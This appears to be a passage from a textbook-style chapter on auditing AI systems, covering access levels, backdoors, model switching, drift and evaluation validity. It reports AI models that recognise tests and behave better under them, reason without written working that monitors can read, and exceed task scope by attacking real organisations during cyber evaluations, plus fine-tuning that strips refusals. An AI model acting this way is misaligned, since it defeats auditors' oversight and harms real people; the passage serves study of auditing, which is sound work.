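Whether an auditor has the outcomes as well as the inputs matters a lot in hiring. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 real applications, half from men and half from women, and the model selects 150 of the men and 100 of the women. From the applications alone, the auditor can report that women's selection rate is two thirds of men's. With the recruiters' decisions as well, the auditor can see that they invited 180 men and 120 women, and that the model selected 135 of those men and 90 of those women, or 75% of each group. The model therefore passes a test of equal true-positive rates, at least if the recruiters were right. Koshiyama and colleagues give recruitment as a typical case for access to inputs, which would let the auditor report only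 the difference in selection rates.

The auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex and race, which none of the seven levels mentions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an employer may never have collected this information, and that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools do not let auditors guess it.

A single ladder is also too simple for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and experiment with them, but the developer may never have published the training data. An auditor can therefore have more access to the model than level 5 offers but less access to the training data than level 3 offers.

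Both papers describe white-box access as best suited to internal auditors, because outsiders would need confidentiality and data-sharing agreements. This is practical, but it gives the fullest access to the auditors least independent of the model's makers.

### Records and people

Even an auditor with the top level of access sees only the model, its data and how it was trained. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to surrounding information, such as design documents, source code, details of how customers use the system, and the developer's own test results. Auditors who have those results can spend their time on whatever the developer did not test.

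Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm, which around 2017 began to give an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the design documents could have asked about the weight at the start of the audit, whereas someone studying the feeds from outside could hardly have guessed that it was five.

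*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Auditors might want a model's weights, internal evaluations, incident reports, and transcripts from red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. But Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

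In 1968, Davis's auditors already talked to the program librarian and the machine operators. In the hiring example, a document may record that the cut-off is 0.80, but the auditor has to ask someone to learn that the recruiters chose it because they were short of time. Chiodo adds that the audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can judge that part of the work. People forget things and defend their colleagues, so an auditor still needs the incident reports to check what they say.

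### Auditing without permission

Many of the people who most want an audit will never get inside access to the company. Sandvig and colleagues describe four ways for outsiders to study an internet platform besides reading its code. A researcher might use one of them to test whether a job site shows women worse-paid vacancies than men.

The researcher could ask users what they see, or have them share their searches and results. This does not interfere with the site, but it needs a varied sample of users, which is expensive to recruit. If few women over 50 take part, the researcher will miss discrimination against them. People also misremember, and may not want to discuss their income or health. In other surveys, up to half the answers to some embarrassing questions have been wrong. A browser extension that records the pages would avoid relying on memory, but the researcher still wouldn't know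 what caused the differences between users' results. Women might see worse-paid vacancies because they searched for different jobs.

In a scraping audit, a program sends the site many requests and saves the results. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Scraping works well for anything the site shows to everyone. But the program does not behave like a real user, and the researcher cannot isolate a cause without users who differ in only one trait.

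Sock puppets are fake users run by a program. The researcher creates pairs of accounts that match in everything except sex, and compares the vacancies they see. This is the closest equivalent of the résumé experiments, and it can be used to study sensitive subjects that real users would rather not discuss. But the researcher has to deceive the site, and enough fake accounts might change how the algorithm being studied behaves.

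A crowdsourced audit replaces the fake users with paid or volunteer testers, who run assigned searches and send in the results. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of the four, largely for legal reasons. They found it absurd that a researcher might break the law by having a program imitate a user, but not by hiring people to carry out the same scripted searches. The main drawback is the cost of recruiting enough testers.

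Their legal worry came from the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. In 2014, it seemed that breaking a website's terms of use might be a crime, and one of the four had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and other researchers later sued the government because they wanted to test housing and job sites with fake accounts. In 2020, a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms of use is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money. Neither ruling prevents a company from closing a researcher's accounts or suing for breach of contract.

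### Asking the platforms for data

Researchers once got much of their data through interfaces that the platforms offered. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report, which concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

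In the European Union, researchers have a legal right to some of this data. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the service. The European Commission announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and that it is unclear how far the rules apply to conversations without a web search.

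Getting non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act is slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) describes a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller listed the conditions for access. Applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a systemic risk, meet security standards and apply separately for each platform. National regulators may question them over several rounds. According to Bruns's notes on the talk, regulators had not approved a single application by mid-September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using such access to investigate Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, unless AlgorithmWatch had only applied for access.

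In hiring, the law covers only the largest services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists LinkedIn among the companies the law covers, so a researcher could ask for data on how LinkedIn recommends jobs. A tool that one employer uses to rank its applicants is far too small to be covered.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor see only inputs and outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because nobody can try every input. Suppose a dishonest engineer has trained the ranking model to give the top score to any application that contains a certain string of 12 letters and digits. There are 36¹², or nearly five billion billion, such strings, so an auditor with 30,000 test applications has almost no chance of including the right one. Someone reading the code of a payroll program could find a rule like that.

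White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to find a slight change to a photograph that makes a face-recognition system fail. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An auditor who sees only the outputs can change one number at a time and check whether the system becomes less sure of its answer, which takes about 150,000 queries. With the weights, the auditor can find the effect of a small change in every number at once, using a single calculation forwards and backwards through the network. These effects make up the gradient, which the auditor can use to adjust the photograph in a direction that makes failure more likely.

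Text is harder to search this way because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. But Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both leading models in 2023, came from white-box methods. Researchers developed the attacks on a model with public weights, and the same attacks worked on the closed models. This supports the case for white-box methods, but it also means that an auditor without access to a model's weights can sometimes use another model's instead.

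Auditors with more access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo that training almost entirely. An auditor who tries this learns whether the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, which matters if the weights might leak or customers can do their own fine-tuning.

Another test uses the model's internal activity. If no classifier can predict an applicant's sex from that activity, the model is unlikely to treat men and women differently. Casper and colleagues describe the same test for whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Finding no such information would be stronger evidence than any list of examples, although a better classifier might still find it.

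Black-box tests also examine the product as a whole. If it has a separate filter for offensive answers, the auditor cannot tell whether the model avoided giving them or the filter removed them. A developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor either. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in certain kinds of model, a developer can plant a backdoor like the secret string that even someone with all the weights cannot feasibly detect. The proof assumes that some cryptographic problems are hard to solve.

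Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so only tests of the finished model show how it behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every part. A crash test works on any car, and an auditor can likewise use the same job applications to test every vendor's ranking model, even after a redesign. Black-box testing is cheap, needs less expertise and reveals few secrets. It is also much easier than testing human recruiters, who would have to judge thousands of invented applications and might behave better than usual while the auditor watched.

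The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about developers' intentions, which US law often takes into account, and that auditors will sometimes need more than black-box access. How much they need depends on the audit criteria. To estimate how often a new name changes an applicant's score, 300 randomly chosen applications and the 3/n rule are enough, and seeing the model's weights would add little. If the criterion is that the model must never help to build a weapon, even when skilled people try to make it do so, a random sample is nearly useless and the auditor needs the strongest available search for failures. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to state what access they had, which seems the minimum readers should expect.

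### Secure rooms, research interfaces and escrow

Companies have several reasons for refusing access. A developer's training methods may be its most valuable secret. Someone who copies the weights has the whole product and might remove its safeguards. The training data may contain thousands of people's CVs, and European privacy law allows auditors to process such data only as far as necessary. Publishing rules can also help people get around them, which is why Reddit kept secret the part of its ranking code that confuses spam programs.

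Some companies go further and say that auditors would gain nothing from looking inside the system. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated. The case of New York City's DNA software also counts against it, since the analysts needed the code to explain their test results.

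These are mostly reasons not to publish a model, and an auditor can look inside a model that hasn't been published. One option is a research interface, which lets the auditor run programs on the model and get results back while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In one version, the auditor first practises on a mock model and mock data, then submits the finished tests to run on the real ones. The design is difficult because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal readings that look harmless individually. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for the developer to object to a request and for someone to settle the dispute.

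Another option is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors have full access but cannot take anything away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditors also routinely see confidential records, under contracts and professional rules that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be the bigger risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

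The third compromise is escrow, which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed in 2010. A trusted outsider holds a copy of the algorithm for experts to examine. Sandvig and colleagues admired the idea, though they still had doubts about code audits. But a deposited copy also gives the auditor something to compare with the system that customers encounter.

### The audited model and the one in use

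Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. This is true only if the auditor tests the system that customers use. A vendor could recognise requests from the auditor's account and send them to a fairer model, or pass the audit honestly and replace the model the next day. Davis had the same worry about payroll programs in 1968.

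A switch can also happen without dishonesty, for instance when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta released. Eleven gave measurably different answers. The researchers had to compare many answers to each question to allow for random variation between runs.

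An auditor without the weights can check whether the official audit interface runs the same model that customers use by sending the same applications through it and through an ordinary customer account. If the two models disagree on at least 1% of applications, a random sample of 300 will reveal a difference about 95% of the time. The test fails if the vendor can tell which customers are auditors, so accounts that hide the auditor's identity (sock puppets) remain useful even to auditors with official access.

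This comparison cannot detect a switch after the audit. Researchers have therefore asked whether auditors can choose questions so that a vendor can later change the model only slightly without contradicting its earlier answers. Auditors can do this for the two-weight ranking model. An applicant with one year of experience and no degree scores 0.078, and an applicant with a degree and no experience scores 0.107. From these two scores, the auditor can work out both weights and therefore the score of every possible applicant. If the vendor later changes either weight, some scores will no longer match the auditor's predictions.

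Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang (2022) studied the general problem of estimating a model's fairness so that the estimate stays accurate for every model in a known family that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. If the family is simple, a few well-chosen questions can rule out most of the alternatives. Augustin Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved that when the family is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. The vendor could keep the 300 answers the auditor saw and change all the others.

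Large neural networks come close to that kind of flexibility, so the mathematics is of little help to auditors where they need it most. The good results also assume that the auditor knows the model's family. If the vendor wrongly says that the model is a weighted sum, the auditor can't prove anything by asking two questions.

Conventional software has a simpler solution, the cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and the formula is designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. After testing the payroll program, the auditor records its hash. Anyone with a copy can later compute the hash again, and if the two hashes match, the copy is the program that passed.

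A model's weights are also a file, and an auditor can hash them just as easily. The vendor can publish the hash without revealing the weights, but customers cannot compute the hash of a file on someone else's computer. The same is true of payroll software that runs on a vendor's servers. The important difference is between programs customers hold and services they reach over the internet, and AI is harder to check mainly because more of it comes as a service.

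There are ways to close this gap, each with its own assumptions. Some chips can sign a list of the files they have loaded, which the auditor can rely on if they trust the chip's maker. A vendor can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular score came from the weights that match the published hash, without revealing those weights. Producing these proofs takes far more computing than producing the scores, so they have been impractical for the largest models.

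A matching hash also gives little evidence of where the weights came from. Software engineers can make the same source code produce an identical program every time, so an auditor can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Training a large model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, because the calculations run in parallel and do not always finish in the same order. The auditor may therefore be unable to confirm that the vendor used the training data it described.

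A vendor can change the product's behaviour without changing the weights, by editing the filter or the instructions that the model receives with every application. The auditor would have to hash the weights, filter and instructions together. Even then, the employer could move the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.90 without changing any file on the vendor's computers, so the hash would stay the same.

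## How long a finding stays true, and whether test behaviour matches use

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the audit. But most files do change, and even an unchanged model can give worse answers when it is later applied to different people or tasks. A model may also behave differently in an audit than in use, in which case the finding was never true of the system people rely on.

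### Patching and retraining

Suppose the tax authority publishes a new table in January and a programmer updates the payroll program. The auditor compares the two versions line by line and finds that only the table has changed. The routine that adds up hours doesn't use the table, so last year's evidence about that routine still holds. The auditor checks the new tax amounts and then runs regression tests, which repeat the old tests of everything else in case the change broke something.

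Now suppose the employer trains the ranking model on one more record, an applicant with five years of experience and no degree whom the recruiters turned down. The model scores this applicant 5 × 0.078 = 0.39, and the record says 0, so the error is −0.39. By the training rule from before, the weight for experience changes by:

0.01 × (−0.39) × 5 ≈ −0.02

After the update, the weight for each year of experience falls from 0.078 to about 0.058, while the weight for a degree stays at 0.107. Every applicant with any experience now scores lower. Before the update, someone with 18 months of experience and no degree scored 0.117 and ranked above a new graduate, who scored 0.107. Now that person scores 0.088 and ranks below the graduate, although neither of them resembles the applicant in the new record.

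If a model has only two weights, an auditor can work out exactly which applicants a change affects. But comparing two versions of a model with billions of weights gives a list of billions of small changes, and nobody can tell from it which applicants they affect. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this "changing anything changes everything" in a 2015 paper on maintaining machine learning systems.

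Overall accuracy can stay the same even when a new model makes different decisions about individual people. Suppose an old and a new hiring model each disagree with the recruiters about 10 applicants out of 100. If the two groups of 10 don't overlap, 20 applicants get a different decision from the new model, but its accuracy is still 90%.

Sometimes accuracy changes too. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The older version was right 84% of the time and the newer one 51%, about the same as guessing. A company whose product requested "GPT-4" without specifying a dated version got the newer one automatically. Customers can often request a dated version, but only until the provider retires it.

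Further training on one subject can also change a model's answers on another. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, it gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave people. The researchers had picked questions that showed the effect well, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use. An auditor who reran only the coding tests would have missed the change.

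Patches to conventional software can also have effects beyond the code they change. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had switched on an old trading function, and the eighth server still had that function. That server sent out millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A physical configuration audit, which compares the installed files with the release, would have caught the mismatch. An auditor can misjudge how far a patch's effects reach, but has a way to find out. After a model is retrained, the auditor mostly has to start testing again, and the 300 clean tests of the old version no longer limit the failure rate of the new one.

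### Drift

A model's accuracy can also fall without any change to the model. This can happen because of drift, a change over time in the data the model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer.

Suppose the model judges 95% of applicants with degrees correctly and 70% of those without. At the time of the audit, 80% of applicants have degrees, so its accuracy is:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

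The employer then advertises more widely, and a year later only 40% of applicants have degrees:

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

The model treats each kind of applicant exactly as before, but it now makes twice as many mistakes. The employer can anticipate this kind of drift just by counting how many applicants have degrees.

The other kind is harder to notice. Suppose the mix of applicants stays the same but the job changes, so that what people learned in their degrees becomes less useful. If accuracy for graduates falls from 95% to 85%, overall accuracy falls to 82%. Counting applications won't reveal the drop, because the mix hasn't changed. The employer finds out only by learning who was suited to the job, which may take a year for the people it hired and never happens for the people it rejected.

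A payroll program can also become wrong without any change to its code, because last year's tax table is out of date in January. But the tax authority announces the date of the change and publishes the new table.

### The sepsis alarm

The best-known case of a model doing worse in use than in its maker's tests involves sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment matters a lot. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, sold a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although there was very little independent evidence about how well it worked.

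In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. They compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

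One measure Wong and colleagues used was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At the hospital's alert level, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors who acted on the alerts would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so for most of the rest the alert gave staff little new information.

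Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital, as Epic expected customers to do. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which probably explains part of the gap between their figures. The study doesn't show that the model got worse over time, because it may never have worked well in Michigan. These caveats make little difference to a hospital deciding whether to trust the published figures.

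Clearer evidence of drift came a few months after the study period. When Covid patients arrived in spring 2020, the model's daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Michigan switched the alerts off.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The last change matters because a model that relies on the doctor's order can look accurate in a test but be of little use on the ward. But training on local patients gives each hospital a different model, so a study at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

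### When to audit again

The simplest remedy is to repeat the audit whenever the system changes. This suits payroll software, where releases are rare and most old evidence still applies. An employer who retrains a ranking model every week would need 52 audits a year. Someone also has to decide which changes require a new audit, and the company has a reason to call most of them minor. Even if every change led to an audit, drift would not trigger one, because it doesn't alter the system's files.

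Makers of medical devices in the United States can get some changes approved in advance. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

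For a sepsis alarm, such a plan might allow retraining on each hospital's records if the new version catches at least 80% of the cases in records kept out of training. If it catches fewer, the hospital keeps the old version. Retraining is then much like the yearly update to a tax table, an expected change with a test for it. The manufacturer has to foresee its changes and design the tests years ahead, and the regulator has to judge the tests before seeing any results. Problems that the tests do not measure can still go unnoticed, since an alarm could catch 80% of cases overall but far fewer among children.

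A third possibility is to monitor the system continuously. Accountants had this idea by 1991, when Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that monitored billing data and alerted auditors to anything unusual. Lupo and colleagues want to monitor AI agents in the same way. They compared 13 frameworks for AI audit and assurance and concluded that the frameworks mostly rely on documents and lack the automation needed for continuous monitoring. Lupo's team would ask whether each control suits the risk, works in operation, and can be maintained at a cost the organisation can afford. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also argues that tests before release cannot be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and requiring developers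 to renew their authorisation.

Monitoring can produce too many false alarms. If an employer runs 20 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about six a month, and staff may stop reading them. Monitoring can also be slow to detect changes in small groups. With 100 checked decisions a month, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be obvious within a month or so. If only five of the applicants each month are women over 50, the same fall in their group could take about a year to show.

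The company usually runs the monitor, so its output counts as an audit only after someone independent has checked it. One way to check is to run the monitor on cases with known answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models, did this with an automated monitor for cheating during evaluations. It used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 known cases and reports 40 new ones, the true number of new cases may be nearer 50, assuming they are no harder to spot than the known ones.

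### The car that recognised its test

All of these remedies assume that the system behaves the same whether or not an auditor is testing it. Lainhart and Snyder complained that computer operators took special care over "the auditor's run". Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full emissions controls only during those tests.

Regulators approved cars by measuring their exhaust as they ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University reported on three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, one of which emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times. Both models had passed the laboratory test. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to American regulators that its software recognised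 the test and applied the full emissions controls only during it.

Moritz Contag and colleagues later reverse-engineered the engine software and published their analysis in 2017. They found that the software compared the distance the car had covered with curves that matched the official test schedules. They then wrote a program to search for similar checks in roughly 900 versions of the software, and it flagged more than 400.

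The laboratory tests accurately measured how the software behaved under test, not in use, so more of them would only have made the regulators more confident. As with New York's DNA software, testing revealed the discrepancy, and investigators had to read the code to explain it. The code also showed that the discrepancy was intentional, because a rule that checks for an official test schedule has no innocent purpose.

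*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations hard to deceive, for which Brundage's institute has proposed levels of assurance. A developer could program the ordinary software around a model to behave differently during tests, and a code reviewer might find that rule. But a model can also learn in training to tell tests from real use, without anyone planning it, and then there is no line of code for a reviewer to find.

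The two-weight ranking model could not do this, because it receives only an applicant's years of experience and whether they have a degree. A language model receives the whole application, along with any instructions and often some information about the user.

### Who seems to be asking

In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues of whether models treat people differently depending on who they seem to be. The study used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the email address of any logged-in user. The researchers made up accounts for 280 people in four groups of 70: well-known figures in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were the same for everyone and had nothing to do with the user's identity.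 Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problem. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Its refusal rate did not change noticeably.

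The effect was much larger for some individuals. Claude was 7.3 points less likely than average to treat requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI. Claude reasoned before answering 19% of borderline requests from ordinary users, but 51% of those from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

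Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Twenty-two models reported less confidence to Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. On GLM-5.2, which they tested with all 280 identities, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell only the 45th largest. An auditor therefore can't draw up a single list of names to avoid.

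Shifts of one or two points will rarely decide whether a model passes an audit, and two of the tasks measured only the model's self-reports. The larger individual effects are more worrying, because auditors of leading models are often well known in the field or work for organisations that are. An auditor can test for these effects by also running the same cases under an ordinary identity. Reading the model's reasoning is unlikely to be enough. The user's identity came up in 64% of the reasoning from GLM-4.6, an older model, and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, but in less than 3% from the latest GPT and Claude models. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

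### Suspecting a test

Models also directly assess whether they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study in which models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could, but overestimated how often they were being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

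In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the institute's findings, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that an earlier model in the same line, Mythos Preview, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. The two figures do not measure a trend because the tests were different. Mythos Preview suspected it was being evaluated most often in the tests that mattered most for loss of control, such as those of whether a model resists shutdown.

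The 96% counts runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It doesn't measure whether the model was convinced or acted differently as a result. A model that always considered this possibility would pose no problem for auditors if it behaved the same whether or not it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation invariance.

To find out whether suspicion of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic used interpretability tools to read Mythos 5.2's internal activity during Anthropic's own automated audits. A model judge then scored each transcript and found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or by how much, an omission cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation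 awareness*. An auditor needs to know both, because the audit results will be too good if suspicion makes a model more careful, and too bad if it makes the model careless because nothing seems to be at stake.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. An auditor of Fable 5.2 whose tests resembled the version with the benchmark sentence would report about a fifth of the rate found without it, and it isn't clear that either rate matches the one in real work.

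A model's written reasoning sometimes shows auditors that it suspects a test, but newer models need to write out less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before got no further than problems of about six minutes. AISI still considers it useful to monitor written reasoning, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

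### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Models have also made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside company. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet.

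The models had been told something false, which partly excuses them. AISI's own tests that summer had no such error, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

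Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had earlier named "motivated reasoning" as one of the causes, along with a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

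Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might argue that the model misbehaved only because it knew the test was fake, but a model that is willing to do harm whenever it decides that nothing is real may decide this about real people too. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement.

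### Sampling from real use

Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits when researchers tested them outside the laboratory, and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants AI models checked in a similar way. He told Krywko that auditors have to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". An auditor could examine a random sample of the model's ordinary work instead of setting it tests.

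Steinhardt is not convinced, because sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". A model has no ordinary use to sample before its release, which is when an audit could prevent the most harm. After release, a sample covers only situations that have already come up. Similarly, road tests could find Volkswagen's emissions only once the cars were on the road.

Sampling can also miss rare problems. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 runs. Six of those runs accounted for the three incidents the review found, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). An auditor who picked 300 runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

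Software can read far more than people can, but people have to specify what it looks for. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The second search is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, although a Claude model may share some blind spots with the models it was checking. The search is much weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

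An auditor can combine sampling with testing. The employer could give the auditor 300 of last month's applications, with the scores the model gave them at the time. The auditor would openly resubmit them as a test to the same version of the model. If the scores differ by more than they do between two ordinary runs, the model behaves differently under test. The auditor does not need to know the correct score for any applicant to detect this. This is metamorphic testing again, with the audit itself as the change that should have no effect. The method needs the employer's records and care with applicants' personal data, and it works only for the kinds of applicant who have already applied.

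## Frameworks for auditing during development

Auditors who sample a product's real use are too late to prevent the first harm, so they may need to start while developers are still building the product, as software auditors often do.

Three frameworks apply the same idea to learned models, and they differ mainly in where the criteria come from. SMACTR takes its criteria from the company's own principles. The life-cycle framework of Koshiyama and colleagues uses a short list of technical properties, and AMLAS starts from the accidents the system could cause.

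### The five stages of SMACTR

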